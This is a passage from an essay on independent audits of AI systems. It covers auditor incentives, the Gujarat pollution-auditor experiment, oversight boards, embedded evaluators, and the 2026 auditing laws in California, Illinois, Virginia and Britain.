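Auditors also need to be competent, and two teams with different gaps in their knowledge will miss different faults. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. Requiring competence can conflict with requiring independence, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, or would like to.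 A strict ban on such ties would leave few qualified auditors.

Access matters for the same reason. Chiodo thinks that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people.

A developer won't show its security records to an auditor who might publish them, and its users' conversations deserve protection too. But if a verdict stays secret, as it did in the AstraZeneca audit, nobody can compare it with others. A sensible compromise is to keep sensitive evidence private and publish the scope, criteria and conclusions. Desai, too, wants reports to state what the assessor left out as well as what they found.

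These norms can't make up for a lack of good tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Even an honest, expert auditor with full access would face both problems.

### How the fee affects the verdict

A company that hires its own auditor can give next year's contract to someone else if the auditor is too strict. An auditor who knows this can affect the verdict without taking a bribe, by settling each doubtful point in the client's favour.

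Shopping for a lenient auditor makes things worse. Suppose a chatbot is close enough to the standard that 30% of competent auditors would pass it. A developer that hires one at random has a 30% chance of a pass. If the developer can sound out three auditors before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass the chatbot is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With five auditors, it is 83%. (This assumes that the auditors form their opinions independently and reveal them before they have the contract.)

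A competitor with an identical chatbot that hires the first auditor it contacts has only a 30% chance of passing, so identical chatbots may get different verdicts because one developer contacted more auditors. The public sees only the audits that developers went through with. Most of these will be passes, so auditors will seem to agree much more than they do.

Careful auditors also suffer if customers can't tell their reports from hasty ones. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor who wants the White House accord to include rules for the profession argues that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut. The auditor stands to benefit from such a market, but the argument could still be right, because a developer that only needs a certificate has little reason to pay for three months of work when it can get one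 after three weeks.

Without rules, reputation may not be enough to keep auditors honest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. Andersen had a reputation to protect when it approved those accounts, but in 2000 it earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it. Reputation also works only if people eventually discover the truth, as they did with Enron. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a hiring tool was biased.

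### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about who should pay auditors comes from a field experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. The scheme already had a rule about competence, since auditors had to be certified.

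The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the treatment group, the experiment changed four things over two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. These are called back-checks.
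4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had wrongly cleared at least 52 of every 100 plants. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

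The control group's auditors would have looked very reliable to anyone who only compared their verdicts, because they passed almost every plant. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on plants in the treatment group than on similar plants in the control group. Their reporting depended on who had hired them and whether anyone might check, so the results were not simply due to better auditors.

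### How far the result carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors reported a number that could be compared with a legal limit. When a back-check found three times as much dust as the auditor had reported, something was clearly wrong. An overseer of AI auditors could also back-check factual findings, such as how often a chatbot directs distressed users to a crisis line. Back-checks would be much less useful against an auditor who sincerely thinks that directing those users to a crisis line is all the chatbot should do. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect more honest measurement, but no reason to expect auditors with different values to agree.

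The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors and few companies. In Gujarat, hundreds of plants needed roughly the same measurements. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and each has its own systems and safety policies. An overseer could still draw at random from a short list of qualified teams, but if the list had only two teams, the developer would soon know both very well.

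Back-checks would be easier to copy. Suppose an overseer repeats the tests behind a random fifth of an auditor's findings, and repeating a test always exposes a false finding. An auditor who falsifies five findings then has a 67% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance. In practice, the overseer would have to allow for ordinary variation in a model's outputs before accusing an auditor of falsification.

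Hiring tools resemble Gujarat's plants more than frontier models do, because New York has many employers, competing audit firms and a ratio that all of them must calculate. The city could assign auditors at random to half the employers, pay them from a common fund, and have somebody recalculate a sample of the ratios from the original records. If the ratios in that half were lower, the city would learn how much the usual arrangement inflates them. It would need more power over employers than it has used so far, given how rarely it has found violations.

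### A regulator, licences in tiers and a standards board

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets rules for how they work, inspects samples of their audits and punishes those that break the rules. *Outsider Oversight* recommended an audit oversight board for AI, drawing on experience in finance and other fields.

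Such a board could discourage shopping for unusually lenient auditors by identifying them, but it would not make every audit good. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. The PCAOB looks for risky audits, so this figure overstates how common the problem is. Nobody can produce even a biased figure like this for AI audits, because no one inspects them systematically.

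However, the comparison with financial auditing overlooks that the PCAOB regulates auditors, while a separate board writes the accounting standards that define revenue and profit. An AI board with only the PCAOB's powers could punish an auditor who fabricated a false positive rate, but it couldn't tell auditors whether to compare false positive rates.

A board would also have to decide how much expertise to require of auditors. If the only licence requires the expertise to inspect a frontier developer's training runs, few firms will be able to audit a small company's hiring tool, and those that can will be expensive. If the licence is easy to get, it will be weak evidence that a firm can audit frontier AI. Tiered accreditation would avoid this. A firm could qualify for statistical tests of hiring tools without qualifying to judge defences against model theft, or qualify up to a particular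 assurance level. The tiers would make auditors easier to compare, as long as companies couldn't describe a lower-tier audit simply as "accredited".

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, David Manheim and colleagues (2024) worry that separate efforts to write auditing standards will do harm by producing many inconsistent standards that people ignore. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising the methods as AI changes. Continual revision would suit a field whose tests go out of date quickly, as long as auditors stated in each report which version they used. If the board also set fairness thresholds, it would face the same complaint about its mandate as any other standards committee.

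### Evaluators who work inside the company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in an essay on 12 September 2026. He wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and outside evaluators to work inside the companies to confirm this. According to Krywko, Amodei wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found.

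Having evaluators sit beside the engineers would deal with one of the main reasons auditors disagree, which is that they see different evidence. An evaluator who is there can notice a decision that nobody writes down and ask about it the same day. Chiodo's demand for access to people is easier to meet this way than with occasional visits.

But Chiodo also thinks embedded evaluators would lose their impartiality, because they would have a desk in the office, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

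Capture could also make verdicts less comparable. Evaluators at a cautious company and evaluators at a reckless one would each get used to their own company's habits, and both groups might report that their company was behaving normally. Moving evaluators between companies would help by giving them a basis for comparison. Companies would probably object, reasonably, to admitting somebody who had just spent six months with a competitor, but accounting firms that audit competing companies manage a similar problem with confidentiality rules and separate teams.

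The other dispute is about redaction. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what evaluators publish, but Amodei's plan explicitly bars it from removing findings just because they are unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

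Chiodo goes too far, because some details would help a thief steal a model. Edwards's objection is harder to answer. "Proprietary" could cover nearly everything about how a company trains and tests its systems, and outsiders can't check whether the company had a good reason to remove a passage they can't see. Two companies with the same problems could also redact different amounts, and the one that redacted less would look worse.

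California's new law on verification organisations has a useful rule for a similar case. An auditor that redacts its annual report to the state must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The auditor makes these redactions, not the company it audits. If Anthropic's evaluators controlled the redactions, or an outside body could inspect the originals, readers would have less need to trust Anthropic.

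### What the new rules actually settle

Governments, standards bodies and companies have already adopted several measures. A measure can specify who may audit, how they should do it, or which ethical norms the audited system has to meet:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who may audit | How they audit | Which ethical norms apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published in 2025 | Yes, for firms that certify AI management systems | Partly | No |
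| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Yes, for auditors that want state designation | Partly; applicants propose their own methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by 1 January 2029 | Yes, for audits of compliance with state law | Partly, through rules on conduct and reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Only that they must be independent third parties | Partly, through rules on access, records and publication | It lists topics; the developer sets most of the norms |
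| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; orders a study of licensing | Not yet | No | No |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Only that they must be independent | No | It names some risks but sets no limits |
| UK assurance roadmap | Policy paper from September 2025 | Not yet; it prepares for professional certification | Not yet | No |

None of the seven specifies how large a gap between men and women is too large, or how often a chatbot may fail somebody in distress.

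ISO/IEC 42006 is the furthest along of the common rules for auditors. It applies to the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described earlier, and adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including what expertise auditors need and how to calculate the length of an audit. An accreditation body can confirm that a certifier is competent and impartial. In July 2026 the accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify organisations on AI governance, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). Accreditation should reduce the difference between careful and careless certifiers, but the organisations they certify can still define fairness differently, because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition to them.

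### California and Illinois

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write, by the start of 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether these organisations have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and are free of control by the company they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for example if they misrepresent facts in an audit report or have poor cybersecurity.

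The law allows the company being assessed to pay its auditor at reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result, so the auditor can't earn a higher fee by reporting a favourable one. But the company can still choose its auditor and refuse to hire the same one again, which random assignment prevented in Gujarat. SB 813 also doesn't require random back-checks.

Another provision requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards, where practicable, "to promote consistency, comparability, and reliability". But each applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so the agency might approve two organisations that test for the same risk in incompatible ways. Both organisations would have to report summaries of their methods every year, so other people could at least see the difference.

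SB 813 does not require developers to undergo audits, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework. Developers have one incentive to use it, because a court may treat an audit that follows the state's criteria as relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let a developer with a certified model start such a case with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Legislators were right to drop that presumption, because it would have made a lenient auditor very valuable to developers.

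The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may sell audits. From January 2029, anyone who offers or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must sign a statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the rules, since they already answer to their own board.

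An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer can therefore still write a favorable report and apply once the audit ends. The longer ban would have reduced this temptation but might have deterred some of the few people with the right skills.

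A "covered" audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Ethics audits that go beyond the law, like AstraZeneca's, seem to fall outside this definition. So does an analysis like ProPublica's, which examined a program's scores rather than anyone's internal controls. This is good for journalists, who shouldn't need the state's permission to test a product. But it also means that an unregistered firm could still sell companies favourable verdicts on their ethics, as long as it did not present these as checks on legal compliance.

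Illinois has done the opposite of California by requiring audits before anyone has settled who is qualified to do them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California's designation criteria are due at the same time and its registry a year later, so the first auditors in Illinois may not have had to prove their competence to any state.

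The law also regulates auditors' access, the records they keep and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These rules should make the reports easier to compare than New York's bias audits, some of which disappeared when employers posted new ones.

The norms can still differ between developers. Each must publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and several other topics, and FMG's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit as a check on whether the developer complies with it. In effect, Illinois requires audits to check developers' claims, and developers there will have the usual incentive to promise less. The law also concentrates on catastrophic risk, so an auditor could follow it fully without checking whether the model treats women and men alike.

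### Plans in Virginia and Britain

Virginia's HB 797 directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how Virginia could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, but it may be optimistic about the timing because it is an advocacy group that has supplied lawmakers with information on third-party audits.

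Britain has also been preparing to regulate the profession, though more gradually. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth an estimated £1.01 billion in 2024. Specialist third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that market. The roadmap, published by a government that has since left office, planned a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, which could later become the basis for certifying or registering them. It also treated access to information as a problem to solve.

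Starting with individual auditors makes sense in a market like this, because a shared code can apply to people who audit very different products. But a code that requires auditors to be honest and fair-minded doesn't specify which error rate to compare, so the profession would still need precedents.

### What "independent" means in the White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 covers the companies whose audits will probably get the most attention. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. The two-page document describes four layers of control:

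1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

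The fourth layer could protect auditors, since they would report to directors as well as to the managers whose work they criticise. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those standards might make the audits more comparable, but the companies being audited would write them.

Desai's main criticism is that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Suppose a consultancy designed a developer's system for detecting misuse last year but owns no shares in the company. One developer might call the consultancy independent because it is a separate business, while another might rule it out because it would be assessing its own work. Both could say they had followed the accord, but only the second would have an auditor with no reason to defend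 the system.

The accord is just as vague about what to audit. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible could pass that test. Trump has said he is considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he did not say who would be on it. The board could supply the missing definitions if it had the power and expertise.

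Desai suggests minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins and independent quality reviews. These are reasonable rules, and the companies could adopt them without waiting for a law.

### The objection about fragmented rules

Software companies worry about having to satisfy different rules in every state. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed both laws because they would set separate rules for one state while national and international standards were still developing.

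The objection is partly right, and it applies to comparability as well as to cost. If Illinois lets a developer's former adviser audit it and California does not, the developer may need two auditors, whose reports could differ because of state law rather than anything they saw. But during the wait for a national standard, each company would decide for itself what an audit is. To limit the duplication, SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

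A federal law could replace the separate regimes. OpenAI supported both of California's laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. National rules would let an auditor qualify once for the whole country, though a developer with customers in Europe would still have to follow a second set of rules.

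The California Chamber of Commerce made a different objection to AB 1405. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a registry without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. She was arguing against an earlier draft, and businesses that want to avoid audits have a reason to call the rules premature. But she identified a real weakness, because a registry can't make two honest auditors use the same test, though it can exclude auditors who lie or have a conflict of interest and give people somewhere to complain.

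One version of SB 813 would have had the state develop standards for how auditors assess AI systems. Legislators removed that part and kept the criteria for choosing the auditors. From 2029, every registered auditor in California will have to show a registration number in its advertisements, regardless of how long it spends on an audit.
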